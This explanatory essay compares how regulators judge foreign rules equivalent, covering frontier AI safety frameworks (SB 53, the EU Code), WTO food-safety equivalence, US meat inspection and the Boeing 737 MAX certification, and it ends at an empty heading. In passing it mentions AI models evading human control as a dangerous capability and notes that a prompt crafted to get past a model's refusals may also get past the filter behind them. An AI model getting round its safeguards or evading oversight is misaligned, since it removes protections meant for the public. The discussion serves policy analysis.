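# When two AI safety frameworks are judged equivalent, and what such judgments conceal

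## What it means to call two sets of safety rules equivalent

In August 2025, OpenAI asked California to treat AI developers as compliant with the state's safety requirements if they had signed a parallel set of rules, such as the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. In its letter, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), OpenAI argued that the European code already created requirements similar to many that California was considering.

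OpenAI was asking for an equivalence judgment, which is a decision to accept another regime's rules, or compliance with them, in place of one's own because they are considered equally protective. Governments have long made such decisions about meat, aircraft, radio equipment and personal data. The practice is new in AI, where some of the rules concern models that might help somebody build a biological weapon.

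### The AI documents

Leading AI developers publish frontier safety frameworks, which are policies on how they test their most capable ("frontier") models for dangerous capabilities and limit the risk. A dangerous capability is one that could materially contribute to mass harm, such as helping with biological weapons, advanced cyberattacks, or evading human control. The frameworks are usually built around capability thresholds, which are stated levels of dangerous capability that require stronger safeguards.

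In a simplified example, a developer sets a threshold at the point where a model could guide someone with a biology degree through making a known pathogen. The developer tests each new model on tasks of this kind. If a model does well enough, the developer can release it only with extra protection, such as filters on biological questions and tighter security around the model's weights, the numerical parameters a thief could copy to run the model.

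Claims of equivalence often involve four public documents. Developers of the most capable models can use the safety and security chapter of the EU Code of Practice, published in 2025, to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a frontier safety framework and to report critical safety incidents to the state. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI work, and auditors can certify an organisation against it. The NIST AI Risk Management Framework, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, is voluntary guidance on identifying and handling the risks of AI systems.

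Frontier AI rules share the same basic elements but differ in scope, and a heading-by-heading comparison would miss most of the difference. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank comparison of nine bills, codes and commitments, found four elements in all of them: a written safety framework, its publication, an assessment of risks, and measures to reduce them. But the US state bills cover only catastrophes, with minimum thresholds of 50 to 100 deaths or a billion dollars in damage. The EU regime also covers harms such as rights violations and disrupted infrastructure, and it applies to more models.

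### Five terms and their legal effects

Judging two sets of rules equivalent leaves both in force. TACD's *Briefing Paper on Mutual Recognition Agreements* (2001), from a coalition of US and European consumer groups, contrasts equivalence with harmonisation, which turns two standards into one. Under equivalence, regulators treat two different standards as the same because "in theory" they produce similar results. The importing country normally makes this decision, and it can refuse.

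Under mutual recognition, each side accepts the other's approvals, tests or certificates. This is often a smaller concession than a judgment of equivalence, even though it goes both ways. Correia de Brito, Kauffmann and Pelkmans (2016), in *The contribution of mutual recognition to international regulatory co-operation*, an OECD working paper, explain that the usual agreement covers only competence to test. For example, a laboratory in Ohio tests a radio transmitter against European rules, and the European authorities accept the certificate without testing the radio again. Nobody has to judge whether American radio rules are as good as European ones, because the laboratory doesn't apply the American rules.

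Countries far more rarely recognise each other's rules themselves, which would let a company sell in one country whatever it may lawfully sell in the other. Correia de Brito and colleagues found only two cases of this for goods: the EU's internal market and the arrangement between Australia and New Zealand. In both cases, the countries have closely integrated economies and a good deal of harmonised law.

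An adequacy decision is the European Commission's formal finding that a foreign country protects personal data well enough for data to flow there freely. According to the Commission's *Adequacy decisions*, companies then need no further safeguard, and a transfer to that country is treated like one inside the EU. A single finding therefore covers every recipient in the territory or sector the decision names, careful or careless.

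A deemed-compliance clause treats an individual company as obeying one law because it obeys, or has signed up to, another set of rules. The California Legislature put a narrow one into SB 53. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law or guidance document as a substitute for the state's incident-reporting rules. A developer that chooses the substitute must declare its choice, and it then complies with the state's reporting rules only to the extent that it meets the federal ones. If it falls short, it has broken California's law. Under OpenAI's proposal, a company would have been treated as compliant simply for signing up to the other rules.

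A crosswalk is a table that matches the provisions of one standard or law with those of another, so that a company that has done the work for one can see what remains for the other. It has no legal effect of its own. Readers can mistake the matched rows for a finding that the two protect equally well, but someone can draw up the table without making that judgment.

### Why regimes accept each other's rules

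The obvious reason to judge two sets of rules equivalent is to avoid duplicate testing. A manufacturer selling in five countries may pay for much the same test five times, and the delay is a serious problem in itself. But the savings from ending duplication are modest. Correia de Brito and colleagues cite estimates that regulatory barriers add an average of 21.5% to the cost of exporting US goods to the EU, and 25.4% in the other direction. They think repeated testing and certification probably account for no more than a few percentage points of these increases. Most of the rest comes from having to build products to different rules.

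Accepting the other side's rules therefore brings the larger gain, but it also puts protection at risk. Even recognition of tests has spread mainly where the risks are lower. The same paper found very few agreements in heavily regulated sectors such as chemicals and cars.

Scarce expertise is a different kind of reason, and possibly a better one for AI. Few governments employ people who can find out whether a model gives real help with a biological weapon. Lehane also argued that some tests need sensitive information and national security expertise that a state does not have. Another reason is to reduce confusion. In *Aiming for AI Interoperability*, Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025) cite datasets of more than 200 US laws and regulations on AI and more than 1,400 AI-related standards, and report that companies are unsure which to follow. They expect consistent rules to help new companies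 enter the market and to make it harder for multinational ones to seek out a lenient regulator.

A regulator that never accepts another's rules as equivalent turns away goods as safe as its own. Its inspectors also repeat work that competent people have done elsewhere, when they could be checking products nobody has examined. Food regulators come fairly close to this. In *The Right to Refuse Equivalence of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures*, Delev and Greaves Siew (2024) count just thirty-six decisions recognising equivalence since 1995, although World Trade Organization (WTO) law contains a duty to grant it. They blame the structure of that duty, which lets an importing country refuse until the exporter has proved its case, and they conclude that little will change unless regulators come to trust one another.

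Trust between regulators takes a long time to build, and the attempt can fail. The US and the EU signed a mutual recognition agreement for six product sectors in 1998, and by 2016 only two of the six were working, with about a fifth of the expected trade. According to Correia de Brito and colleagues, the effort still had some value, because regulators had spent years studying each other's systems, and the regulators for medicines and medical devices continued to cooperate.

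In *Policy Alignment on AI Transparency*, written for the non-profit Partnership on AI, Howell and Ifayemi warn against aligning AI rules on the lowest common denominator. They want governments to agree early on common capability thresholds, because the safeguards a model needs depend on what it can do.

### Four questions to put to each case

How much an equivalence judgment is worth depends on the answers to four questions:

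1. What did the judge compare: texts, procedures or outcomes?
2. Against what level of protection?
3. Who judged, and on what evidence?
4. What happens when the facts change?

A text comparison checks whether the two sets of written requirements correspond. It takes little work, but it can mislead in both directions. Suppose two codes each require a developer to test for help with biological weapons before release. Under one, a developer has its own staff put a few hundred questions to the model over two days. Under the other, a developer gives outside biologists a month with a version that has no built-in refusals. The level of protection differs although the texts match. Two countries might also fight salmonella with quite different rules, one on the farm and the other in the slaughterhouse, and end up with equally few illnesses. An outcome comparison would judge both cases correctly, because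 it checks whether the two regimes achieve the same level of protection in practice. A comparison of procedures, such as how often inspectors visit and what they do when they find a fault, falls between the two.

EU data protection law takes some account of outcomes. Article 45 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires the European Commission to consider how a foreign country implements its laws and whether it has an effective independent supervisor. The comparison must also extend beyond privacy law. The EU's guidance, the *Adequacy referential*, devotes a chapter to access to data by police and intelligence services, which a country's privacy statute may hardly mention.

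The outcomes of rules on dangerous AI capabilities are hard to observe. Nobody can rank two AI regimes by the number of catastrophes under each, the way a food regulator can count illnesses, so a judge has to rely on proxies such as test results and records of how well safeguards withstood attacks.

A country's stated level of protection can differ from the level it actually achieves. Article 4 of the WTO's agreement on sanitary and phytosanitary measures, the rules that protect human, animal and plant health, requires an importing country to accept different measures as equivalent if the exporter objectively demonstrates that they achieve the importer's "appropriate level" of protection. A country might declare that it will tolerate one case of food poisoning per million meals, while its own rules result in five. An exporter whose rules result in four would do better than the importer but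 still miss the declared target.

On one reading of a WTO ruling about Australian salmon imports, an importing country may refuse to accept an exporter's measures that miss its target, even if its own measures miss it too. Delev and Greaves Siew find it more persuasive that the exporter need only match what the importer's own measures achieve. They rely on the treaty's purpose of limiting harm to trade, guidance from the responsible WTO committee, and the negotiating record. Their reading removes an easy means of protectionism, but it also requires a country that misses its own target to accept measures that miss it by as much.

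Frontier AI law may not give a figure for the level of protection it requires. California's SB 53 defines catastrophic risk mainly by the size of the harm from a single incident (more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage). It sets no limit on how likely such an incident may be, and it leaves each developer to define its own capability thresholds. There is therefore no stated level of protection for judging whether another regime protects as well as California's.

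Differences in legal wording add to the difficulty. The WTO agreement uses "equivalent" for measures that differ from the importer's but reach the importer's level of protection. The EU Court of Justice's test for adequacy is whether foreign protection is "essentially equivalent", which means it need not be identical but must in fact reach the EU's level. Under California's SB 53, a federal document must contain reporting requirements "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" the state's own.

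The adverbs probably matter less than what they qualify. The European test concerns protection in practice, while California's concerns written requirements and whether the federal document is intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. A federal rule that no federal agency enforced could therefore pass California's test, although California could then act against developers that had opted for it. SB 53 also does not define "substantially". Suppose a federal rule allowed 20 days to report an incident, against California's general limit of 15, but covered more kinds of incident. The statute alone would not settle whether that rule qualified. Lawyers sometimes use the two phrases interchangeably. For example, Reed Smith's note *11 retain EU data transfer adequacy* describes the laws of eleven countries with adequacy decisions as "substantially equivalent" to the GDPR.

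The European Commission proposes an adequacy decision, the European Data Protection Board gives an opinion on it, representatives of the member states approve it, and the Commission adopts it. In food trade, the importing country judges equivalence from evidence the exporting country supplies, and the two may disagree about which measurements count. Sometimes nobody examines any evidence. Correia de Brito and colleagues report that, between Australia and New Zealand, the law in most cases assumes that the two countries' safety objectives are equivalent. This is tolerable between neighbours with such similar institutions but would be reckless elsewhere.

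Whoever judges equivalence also has interests. An importing government may want to protect its farmers, or may want the trade so badly that it accepts a claim of equivalence too readily. In AI, a developer can declare its own framework equivalent to what a law requires. Outsiders see only part of the evidence, since SB 53 lets developers redact what they publish to protect trade secrets and security.

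Finally, a sound judgment can become outdated. The GDPR requires the Commission to monitor developments abroad, to provide for a review at least every four years, and to repeal, amend or suspend a decision as far as necessary once protection is no longer adequate. The Commission adopted its decision on South Korea in December 2021 but did not publish the report on its first periodic review until July 2026. In California, the Office of Emergency Services must revoke a designation when the federal document stops meeting the conditions, but SB 53 sets no deadline for checking whether it still does. Several generations of AI models appear in four years. A finding that two regimes protect equally well against a model that cannot carry out a cyberattack on its own is of little use to a regulator once the next model can.

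## Food safety: how importing countries judge foreign inspection systems

Food is a useful place to start because officials can check an equivalence judgment against the goods. A regulator that has accepted another country's rules can still test the meat when it arrives at the port. The law mostly concerns the earlier stage, when the exporting country is still seeking acceptance.

### What the importer and the exporter each have to do

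Under Article 4 of the WTO's *Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures* (the SPS Agreement), the importing country first has to know how much protection it wants. The treaty defines this "appropriate level of protection" as whatever level the country setting the measure deems appropriate. Many governments call it their acceptable level of risk. The importer should consider harm to trade when choosing the level, and it may not demand very different levels in different situations if the distinction is arbitrary and discriminates against foreign goods.

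According to Delev and Greaves Siew, the WTO's Appellate Body held in the Australian salmon case that a country may express its level of protection in words rather than as a number, as long as the words are not so vague that nobody can apply the treaty. Australia, for example, aims to reduce risk to a very low level but not to zero, and an exporter can't work out from that how many bacteria its food may contain.

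The exporter must then show that its own measures reach that level. In practice, it does this with laboratory studies, disease surveillance and inspection records. It must also give the importer reasonable access, on request, for inspection and testing, including visits to slaughterhouses.

The importer must accept measures that pass this test, but it also decides whether they pass. Delev and Greaves Siew suggest that a WTO panel would check only whether the importer made that decision in good faith. Article 4 also requires countries to discuss equivalence agreements when asked, but not to conclude them.

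Even so, this duty is stronger than the one for most other goods. Rules on the strength of ladders, for example, fall under the WTO's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade*. Under its Article 2.7, governments need only give "positive consideration" to accepting foreign regulations as equivalent, and only if "they are satisfied" with what those regulations achieve, so even excellent evidence gives a ladder exporter no right to acceptance.

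Delev and Greaves Siew found that, despite the stronger duty, governments had formally notified the WTO of only eleven recognitions by January 2024, eight of them by the United States. Equivalence came up in 57 of the 575 trade complaints raised in the WTO's SPS Committee, and developing countries brought 23 of the 57 against developed ones. Recognitions may be rare partly because once an importer has recognised one country, another with equally good evidence can demand the same treatment, and the importer must justify a refusal.

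### Guidance on making the judgment

In October 2001, the SPS Committee, where WTO members discuss these rules, adopted a decision on equivalence to make Article 4 more workable. Under the second revision (G/SPS/19/Rev.2, 2004), reprinted in the WTO's *Major Decisions and Documents* (2018), the importer should explain what its measure is for, identify the risk and state its level of protection. It should normally answer a request within six months, and it can move faster for products it has bought from the same country for years.

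The decision also lets governments recognise a single measure, a group of measures or a whole inspection system. Article 4 mentions only measures, and Delev and Greaves Siew conclude that the duty to accept applies only to them. Importers may therefore choose whether to recognise a whole system, although meat exporters usually need that recognition.

The Codex Alimentarius Commission, the United Nations' food standards body, gives more detailed advice on method. In June 2026 its published guidelines included three on equivalence. The first, from 1999, covers drawing up agreements. The second, from 2003 and last changed in 2008, covers judging sanitary measures. The third, from 2023, covers recognizing entire national food control systems and keeping that recognition up to date.

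The most practical idea in the 2003 guidelines is that the importer should specify an objective basis for comparison, such as a required reduction in bacteria, so that both sides at least argue about the same quantity. Under an earlier draft of the Codex Alimentarius principles, the importer should also use what it already knows about the exporter's inspectors. This saves time, but it can let a good reputation substitute for evidence.

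Codex members have been trying for several years to merge the three texts. About 200 delegates from 70 countries worked on a draft in Cairns in September 2024. They got as far as paragraph 12, then returned the draft to Step 2 of Codex's eight-step procedure for redrafting, USDA recorded. Leprêtre (2024), a food regulation specialist at the law firm Keller and Heckman, reports that the draft omitted some concepts from the originals. Although their governments had two decades of practice, delegates also wanted clearer distinctions between terms such as "requirements", "conditions of trade" and "specified measures". A working group met again in Oslo in March 2026, and DAFF, Australia's agriculture department, scheduled the next full session for October in Perth.

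The Cairns delegates added a useful paragraph, modelled on the 2023 text. They wrote that one country's recognition of another is independent of any recognition in the other direction, and that the two countries may reach different conclusions. This follows from Article 4, because each importer applies its own level of protection. For example, a lenient country may accept chicken from a strict country that rejects the lenient country's chicken.

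### When two treatments are equal, and when they are not

Suppose country A requires processors to heat a chicken product until only one salmonella bacterium in 100,000 survives. In country B, plants first wash the product in acid, which cuts salmonella 100-fold, and then heat it more gently, which cuts the survivors 1,000-fold. Together, the two steps cut salmonella 100,000-fold (100 × 1,000), the same reduction that country A requires. Microbiologists usually count in powers of ten, so they would add 2 and 3 and call this a 5-log reduction.

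A text comparison would fail country B, whose heating rule is a hundred times weaker than A's. An outcome comparison would find the two equal, but only if certain facts hold:

- The batches must start equally contaminated. If B's farms send in birds carrying ten times as many bacteria, 100 survive instead of ten.
- Nothing may grow between the wash and the heating. If the 10,000 bacteria left after the wash double twice while the trays wait, the final count is 40.
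- The heating must work as well on bacteria that have been through the acid as on fresh ones. Exposure to acid can make salmonella more tolerant of heat. If the gentle heating cuts these hardened survivors only 50-fold, 200 remain, and the true overall reduction is 5,000-fold.

An exporter that tested the wash and the heating separately, each on fresh bacteria, would not learn whether bacteria that survive the wash are also more likely to survive the heating. It has to test the two steps in sequence. Layers of protection on an AI model can fail in the same way, since a prompt worded to get past the model's trained refusals may also get past the filter behind them.

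Suppose the product can also carry listeria. Tests have shown that country A's strong heating cuts listeria 100,000-fold too, but nobody has tested either of country B's steps on it. Perhaps the acid cuts listeria 10-fold and the gentle heating 100-fold. Of a million bacteria, 1,000 would then survive in country B, compared with 10 in country A. Consumers in the importing country would be less safe, even though the judgment about salmonella would still be correct.

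Plant-health officials limit their judgments accordingly. The equivalence standard under the international plant protection treaty (IPPC, 2005) generally applies to measures against a specific pest in a particular commodity or class of commodities. A judgment about AI safeguards would need a similar limit. If two developers' models resist requests for help with pathogens equally well, that is little evidence that they resist requests for help with cyberattacks equally well.

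These figures assume that the equipment works. Suppose that each treatment fails completely on one batch in 1,000. In country A, a failure leaves the full million bacteria, which raises the average across all batches from 10 to about 1,010. In country B, if failures are independent, a batch that misses one treatment nearly always gets the other, so the average is only about 22. The two rules looked equal when failures were ignored, but country A's average is now about 46 times country B's, even though country B's individual steps are weaker.

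How often a treatment fails, and whether anyone notices, can therefore matter more than how strong it is. That gives a country importing meat good reason to examine the exporting country's inspectors as well as its rules.

### How the United States judges a foreign meat system

The Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS), part of the US Department of Agriculture, makes these judgments for meat, poultry and egg products. A country that wants to export to the United States first completes a long questionnaire and submits its laws, regulations and testing programmes. FSIS reviews this material under six headings: government oversight, legal authority and food safety rules, sanitation, plants' own plans for controlling hazards, tests for chemical residues, and tests for microbes. Much of this stage consists of comparing texts, although FSIS can also examine results from the testing programmes.

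If the documents are satisfactory, FSIS sends auditors. They visit the ministry, its laboratories and a selection of plants to check whether inspectors do what the documents describe. FSIS then publishes a proposal to make the country eligible, takes public comments and issues a final rule. After that, the foreign government certifies which plants may export. FSIS reviews the country's documents each year and audits it periodically.

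The last check is at the border, where FSIS inspectors look at every shipment's certificate, labels and general condition. A computer system selects some lots for a closer physical examination or laboratory tests. When a lot fails, inspectors refuse it and check later shipments from the same plant more closely. Because most lots get only the basic check, border inspection mainly tests whether the foreign system still deserves FSIS's trust.

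Congress changed the legal test behind this procedure in 1994. Until then, the department had asked whether a foreign meat inspection system was "at least equal to" the American one. For poultry, Congress had required since 1985 that standards be "the same as" those in the United States. The department read this as "at least equal to", but a federal appeals court ruled in 1994 that "the same" meant identical. Later that year, the Uruguay Round Agreements Act, which put the new WTO treaties into effect, made equivalence the test for both meat and poultry.

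Under the new test, the department may accept a different foreign standard if the exporter shows, with scientific evidence or other information, that the standard provides the level of sanitary protection achieved under US standards. Exporters are measured against the protection American rules achieve, not a more ambitious target that American plants miss themselves. This avoids the argument about Australia's salmon. The change didn't have to reduce protection, but it gave officials more to judge, because a difference in method no longer decided whether a foreign standard was acceptable. State inspection programmes inside the United States must still be "at least equal to" the federal one.

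### When Congress stopped the judgment

In 2004, China asked the United States to recognise its poultry inspection system. FSIS was still working on parts of the request in March 2009, when Congress passed a spending law that barred the Department of Agriculture from using its funds to establish or implement any rule allowing imports of Chinese poultry. Members of Congress cited concerns about contaminated food from China. China challenged the ban at the WTO in US–Poultry (China) (DS392).

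The United States argued that only Article 4 of the SPS Agreement applied because the ban concerned its equivalence procedure. As Delev and Greaves Siew explain, the panel held that equivalence is also subject to Articles 2 and 5, which require scientific evidence and a risk assessment. In its 2010 report, the panel found that Congress had acted without either. It also found that the United States had treated China differently from other exporting countries without justification and had caused undue delay. The ban had expired by then, so the panel recommended no further action.

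The panel never decided whether Chinese inspection protected consumers as well as American inspection did. In a review of the case, Regan (2012) regrets that the panel also did not discuss what scientific justification a country needs for an equivalence regime. Under such a regime, the border is closed by default, and the exporter has to prove its case under Article 4. But under Articles 2 and 5, the importer is supposed to have evidence for its own restrictions, including one as severe as a closed border.

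There is a reasonable case for the default. The exporter knows its own slaughterhouses best, and an importer that had to prove each foreign system unsafe before excluding it would discover some of the unsafe ones only after people fell ill. But under the default, the importer also loses nothing by delaying. FSIS did not make China eligible to export poultry from birds slaughtered there until 2019, fifteen years after the request.

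### Brazilian beef in 2017

FSIS had judged Brazil's inspection of fresh beef equivalent, and the United States opened its market in August 2016. On 17 March 2017, Brazil's federal police announced an investigation into meat inspectors accused of taking bribes to let bad products through. FSIS responded by re-inspecting every lot of Brazilian meat that arrived, with extra tests for pathogens.

On 22 June the US Department of Agriculture suspended all imports of fresh Brazilian beef. It reported that FSIS had refused 11% of Brazil's fresh beef since March, compared with about 1% of shipments from the rest of the world. In total, FSIS had turned away 106 lots of Brazilian beef products, weighing about 1.9 million pounds (860 tonnes), over public health concerns, sanitary conditions and animal health issues. The suspension replaced a narrower step by Brazil, which had already stopped five plants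 from shipping to the United States. Brazil's agriculture ministry blamed abscesses caused by a reaction to the foot-and-mouth vaccine.

The two refusal rates are hard to compare because FSIS was closely examining every lot from Brazil but only a sample from other countries. If inspectors had closely examined one in ten lots from other countries, an overall refusal rate of 1% could have meant that they refused 10% of the lots they examined. The department's better argument was that defects kept turning up after Brazil had promised to correct them.

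The department said that none of the rejected lots had reached American consumers. Nobody can say the same about the beef that arrived between the opening of the market and March 2017, because FSIS gave most of those lots only the basic check. The earlier document review and audit had not prevented the problem, and FSIS increased its testing because of a police investigation in another country. The department had said in March that none of the plants implicated in the scandal had shipped meat to the United States, so it was partly luck that the investigation led FSIS to faults in plants the police had not accused.

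FSIS could correct the judgment through border testing because it had physical goods to examine and the power to refuse them. Restoring trust took much longer than withdrawing it, and the United States did not readmit raw Brazilian beef until February 2020, after Brazil had made changes and FSIS auditors had returned to check them.

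## Aircraft certification: reliance on another regulator and the Boeing 737 MAX

Border inspection helped the United States correct its judgment about Brazilian beef, but it would do little to catch a badly designed aircraft. An inspector who compares a new aircraft with its approved drawings will find that they match, even if the design is faulty. Regulators have to find design faults earlier, during certification, when the manufacturer shows that its design meets the safety rules. Two authorities approve the design of an airliner sold in both the United States and Europe, but one of them does most of the examining.

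### How the two authorities divide the work

Under a US–EU agreement in force since May 2011, the authority of the designing country certifies an aircraft, and the other validates that certificate. For a Boeing, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) validates. For an Airbus, they swap roles. FAA and EASA's *Technical Implementation Procedures For Airworthiness and Environmental Certification*, now in its seventh revision, sets out the details. Each authority must give the other's certifications the same validity as those made under its own law.

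This goes further than accepting a laboratory's test certificate. Each regulator keeps its own rules, but for most of a Boeing design, the FAA decides on EASA's behalf whether it meets the European rules.

The validating authority examines an application more closely if the certifying authority classifies it as "Non-Basic" rather than "Basic". A major design change is Non-Basic if it meets any of ten criteria. These include new technology, a novel use of existing technology, a new exemption from a rule, and any subject on the validating authority's published list of safety concerns.

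In a Basic project, the validating authority has no technical involvement. It accepts the other authority's statement that the design meets its rules, and it must approve a design change within 15 working days of a complete application. If it doubts the classification, it must still proceed, but it can audit the case later.

In a Non-Basic project, the validating authority writes a work plan listing what it will examine. Apart from a general familiarisation with the aircraft, it may review only matters that fall under the ten criteria. Its engineers need a justification and their managers' approval before they read even one of the manufacturer's test reports.

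Suppose a manufacturer gives an old airliner new engines, new cockpit displays and a software function that it considers familiar. The validating authority will examine the engines and displays, but probably not the software unless somebody tells it that the function is novel or critical, or its own staff notice this during familiarisation. The scope of its review therefore depends heavily on how the manufacturer and the certifying authority describe the design at the start, when the validating authority knows least about it.

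### The European validation of 2017

In June 2012, Boeing applied to both authorities for approval of the 737 MAX 8 as a new version of the 737, which was first certified in 1967. An earlier version of the procedures, FAA and EASA's *Technical Implementation Procedures for Airworthiness and Environmental Certification* (2015), governed the European validation. According to EASA's *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021), its team concentrated on the main novelties brought to its attention, new compliance problems and differences between the two sets of rules. It looked closely at the engines, the electronically controlled wing spoilers and the cockpit displays, and also examined subjects such as false airspeed readings, wiring and cybersecurity. The FAA certified the aircraft on 8 March 2017, and EASA validated it the same month.

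The function that mattered most was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Boeing needed it to meet handling rules for certain manoeuvres, including the approach to a stall, in which the wings lose lift. MCAS relied on a single sensor measuring the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, so a fault in that sensor could activate it in normal flight. EASA later wrote that MCAS was "not adequately highlighted" to it as either a novel or a critical function.

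Boeing's engineers did not think of MCAS as new, partly because a version already flew on a military tanker based on the Boeing 767. That version worked only at high speed. During flight tests of the MAX, Boeing found that the aircraft handled unacceptably near a stall, so the company extended MCAS to low speeds. Boeing considered high speed the critical case, so it did not update the safety assessment.

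### Two crashes

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. After a sensor gave false readings, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. On 7 November the FAA ordered airlines to add instructions to the flight manual for pilots facing this failure. EASA endorsed the order and published it the same day, so it relied on the FAA for the remedy as well as for the original approval.

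Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019 after a similar failure, bringing total deaths to 346. This time EASA grounded the MAX on 12 March, a day before the FAA did.

### What the joint review found

The FAA then asked a panel of specialists to examine how it had certified the flight controls. The panel had 28 members from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, and Christopher Hart, a former head of the US accident investigation board, chaired it. The panel, called the Joint Authorities Technical Review, published its findings in October 2019 as *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System*.

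The panel found that some FAA staff knew of MCAS, but that the information was scattered across several documents and went to groups that did not work together. FAA engineers could not have learned from the documents Boeing submitted which sensors MCAS used or how far it could move the stabiliser. Boeing did not revise its certification plans when it extended MCAS to low speeds. It also sent the FAA only a summary of its hazard analysis, too late to influence the design.

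The FAA's training board, which decided how much training pilots needed, also lacked information. Around early 2016, Boeing removed the description of MCAS from the draft operating manual without a formal process to ensure that all the relevant specialists agreed. The board therefore could not assess what pilots should know about MCAS.

During its validation, EASA recommended that Boeing submit its analysis of how single and multiple failures would affect the whole aircraft, but Boeing kept it internal. Even if EASA had received the analysis, it would not have revealed the danger, because Boeing had not updated it after adding MCAS.

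Boeing employees did much of the checking. US law lets the FAA authorise a manufacturer's employees to approve work on the agency's behalf, and most aviation authorities have similar arrangements. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the FAA initially delegated acceptance of about 40% of the MAX's certification plans to Boeing, and delegated more as the project went on. The FAA at first kept the safety documents related to MCAS for its own review, but later delegated that review too.

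About 1,500 people worked in Boeing's delegated organisation. The FAA office overseeing them had 45 staff, including 24 engineers, and was responsible for five Boeing aircraft programmes. The panel also found signs that Boeing employees doing the FAA's work were under undue pressure, and that internal procedures discouraged them from contacting FAA engineers directly. It accepted delegation provided that the FAA stays closely enough involved, but believed that FAA involvement in certifying MCAS would probably have led to a safer design.

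EASA was therefore relying on the FAA, which was relying on Boeing. The US–EU procedures allow this because they commit EASA to recognising the FAA's system of delegation. A government that accepted another country's approval of an AI model would also be accepting any tests that country had left to the developer.

### Europe's separate conditions

EASA (2020) reported that about 20 of its experts had worked on the MAX for around 20 months. They ran their own simulator sessions and flight tests, and they extended the review from MCAS to the rest of the flight controls. They found that a fault in one bundle of wires could also move the stabiliser without a command, which the existing wiring rules should have prevented. EASA had chosen to examine how Boeing applied those rules during its first validation, but that review had not caught the problem.

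In January 2021, EASA set its own conditions for the aircraft's return to service in *AD 2021-0039* (2021) instead of adopting the FAA's November 2020 order. The practical differences were small. According to Engineering News' *European Union aviation regulator has cleared Boeing 737 MAX*, both authorities required the same physical changes. But EASA explicitly allowed pilots to switch off a false stall warning that shakes the control column, and it prohibited a type of high-precision navigation. Boeing had not suitably tested how sensor failures would affect this navigation, so EASA ran its own flight simulator tests, and the results did not fully meet EASA's regulatory objective.

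Patrick Ky, then head of EASA, told members of the European Parliament that the 2011 agreement had led to less and less European involvement in aircraft the FAA had approved. He said EASA would now judge American products more independently, according to AIN's *EASA Clears Boeing 737 Max for Return to Service* (2021).

### The 2020 law and the return to reliance

The US Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. It requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that acts on the flight controls without a pilot's command, including how it can fail. The FAA must approve the individual employees who do delegated work, and company managers who interfere with them face penalties. The FAA must also check a manufacturer's assumptions about pilots' behaviour before delegating certain critical findings. These reforms help EASA indirectly, because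 the FAA has more information to pass on.

The rules between the FAA and EASA have moved towards less checking. In September 2017, six months after the MAX's approval, the two authorities signed a sixth revision of these rules, which allowed more approvals without technical involvement, according to AviTrader's *FAA and EASA update aviation safety agreement* (2017). The crashes did not reverse this policy for long. The seventh revision took effect in November 2024, and the FAA's *US-EU Safety Agreement* lists an amended version in force since 10 June 2025.

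The seventh revision requires both authorities to measure their progress in reducing the validating authority's involvement. For Non-Basic projects they count working hours, and for new aircraft types they also count flight-test hours and formal technical issues. None of these figures shows whether a review missed a dangerous fault, and an authority that raised more issues would appear to be making less progress. The two sides also audit samples of each other's approvals, but an audit can question an issued certificate on safety grounds only if it identifies an unsafe condition.

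The revision also states that existing technology is not automatically novel because a manufacturer uses it on a product line for the first time. Boeing's engineers reasoned in much the same way about MCAS and the tanker. EASA would still have good grounds for examining MCAS closely, since it used the stabiliser in a new way and the procedures allow more scrutiny of features linked to past accidents. It would have weaker grounds if the next dangerous function looked familiar and had not been linked to an accident.

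The FAA certified the largest version, the 737 MAX 10, on 20 October 2026. EconoTimes' *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX-10, Triggering Safety Upgrade Deadlines* (2026) reports that this set a deadline for safety upgrades to MAX aircraft registered in the United States. EASA had secured Boeing's agreement in 2021 to make the angle-of-attack readings more reliable, first on the MAX 10 and then on aircraft already in service. EASA also said it would use its own validation of the MAX 10 to check improvements to Boeing's safety analysis.

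### Were the rules at fault, or their application?

American and European certification standards were closely aligned, and much of the failure lay in how Boeing and the FAA applied them. An existing rule required manufacturers to show that trained pilots could safely use cockpit equipment, but Boeing did not identify MCAS as needing that assessment. The wiring also violated an existing rule.

Two countries could write the same safety limit into law and get very different protection from it, depending on how each applies it. For the 737 MAX, the probability of a "hazardous" MCAS failure had to be no more than one in ten million. Boeing multiplied the probability of a system failure by a one-in-1,000 probability that the aircraft would be in a particular part of its range of speeds and manoeuvres. The system could then fail with a probability of one in 10,000 and still pass (1/10,000 × 1/1,000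 = 1/10,000,000). The Joint Authorities Technical Review considered the one-in-1,000 figure to be meant for choosing flight tests, not for this calculation. Without that figure, a system that only just passed would miss the limit by a factor of 1,000.

But the shared rules were also flawed. A manufacturer that modifies an approved aircraft must reassess the parts it changes and any parts affected by the change. Boeing had not changed the angle sensors, and MCAS did not affect how they worked, so the rule did not require Boeing to reassess them, even though MCAS made a false reading far more dangerous. The panel found that Boeing and the FAA had followed this rule, and it recommended that the FAA revise it together with other authorities because their approaches were harmonised.

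The assumptions about pilots were also weak. FAA guidance for test flights often allowed one second to recognise a failure and three to react. The panel found no studies to support those figures, and a NASA study had found that airline pilots took substantially longer, even when they expected the event. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees a second, so Boeing expected it to move just over one degree before the pilot responded. If the pilot took eight seconds, the stabiliser would move twice as far.

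The failure probably came more from poor application of the rules than from the rules themselves, since the panel found that closer FAA involvement would have improved the design under the existing rules. But the panel already knew where the fault was when it made that judgment. Comparing the text of the American and European rules on modified aircraft would have correctly shown that they were aligned, without revealing that both had the same gap.

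### The accident record

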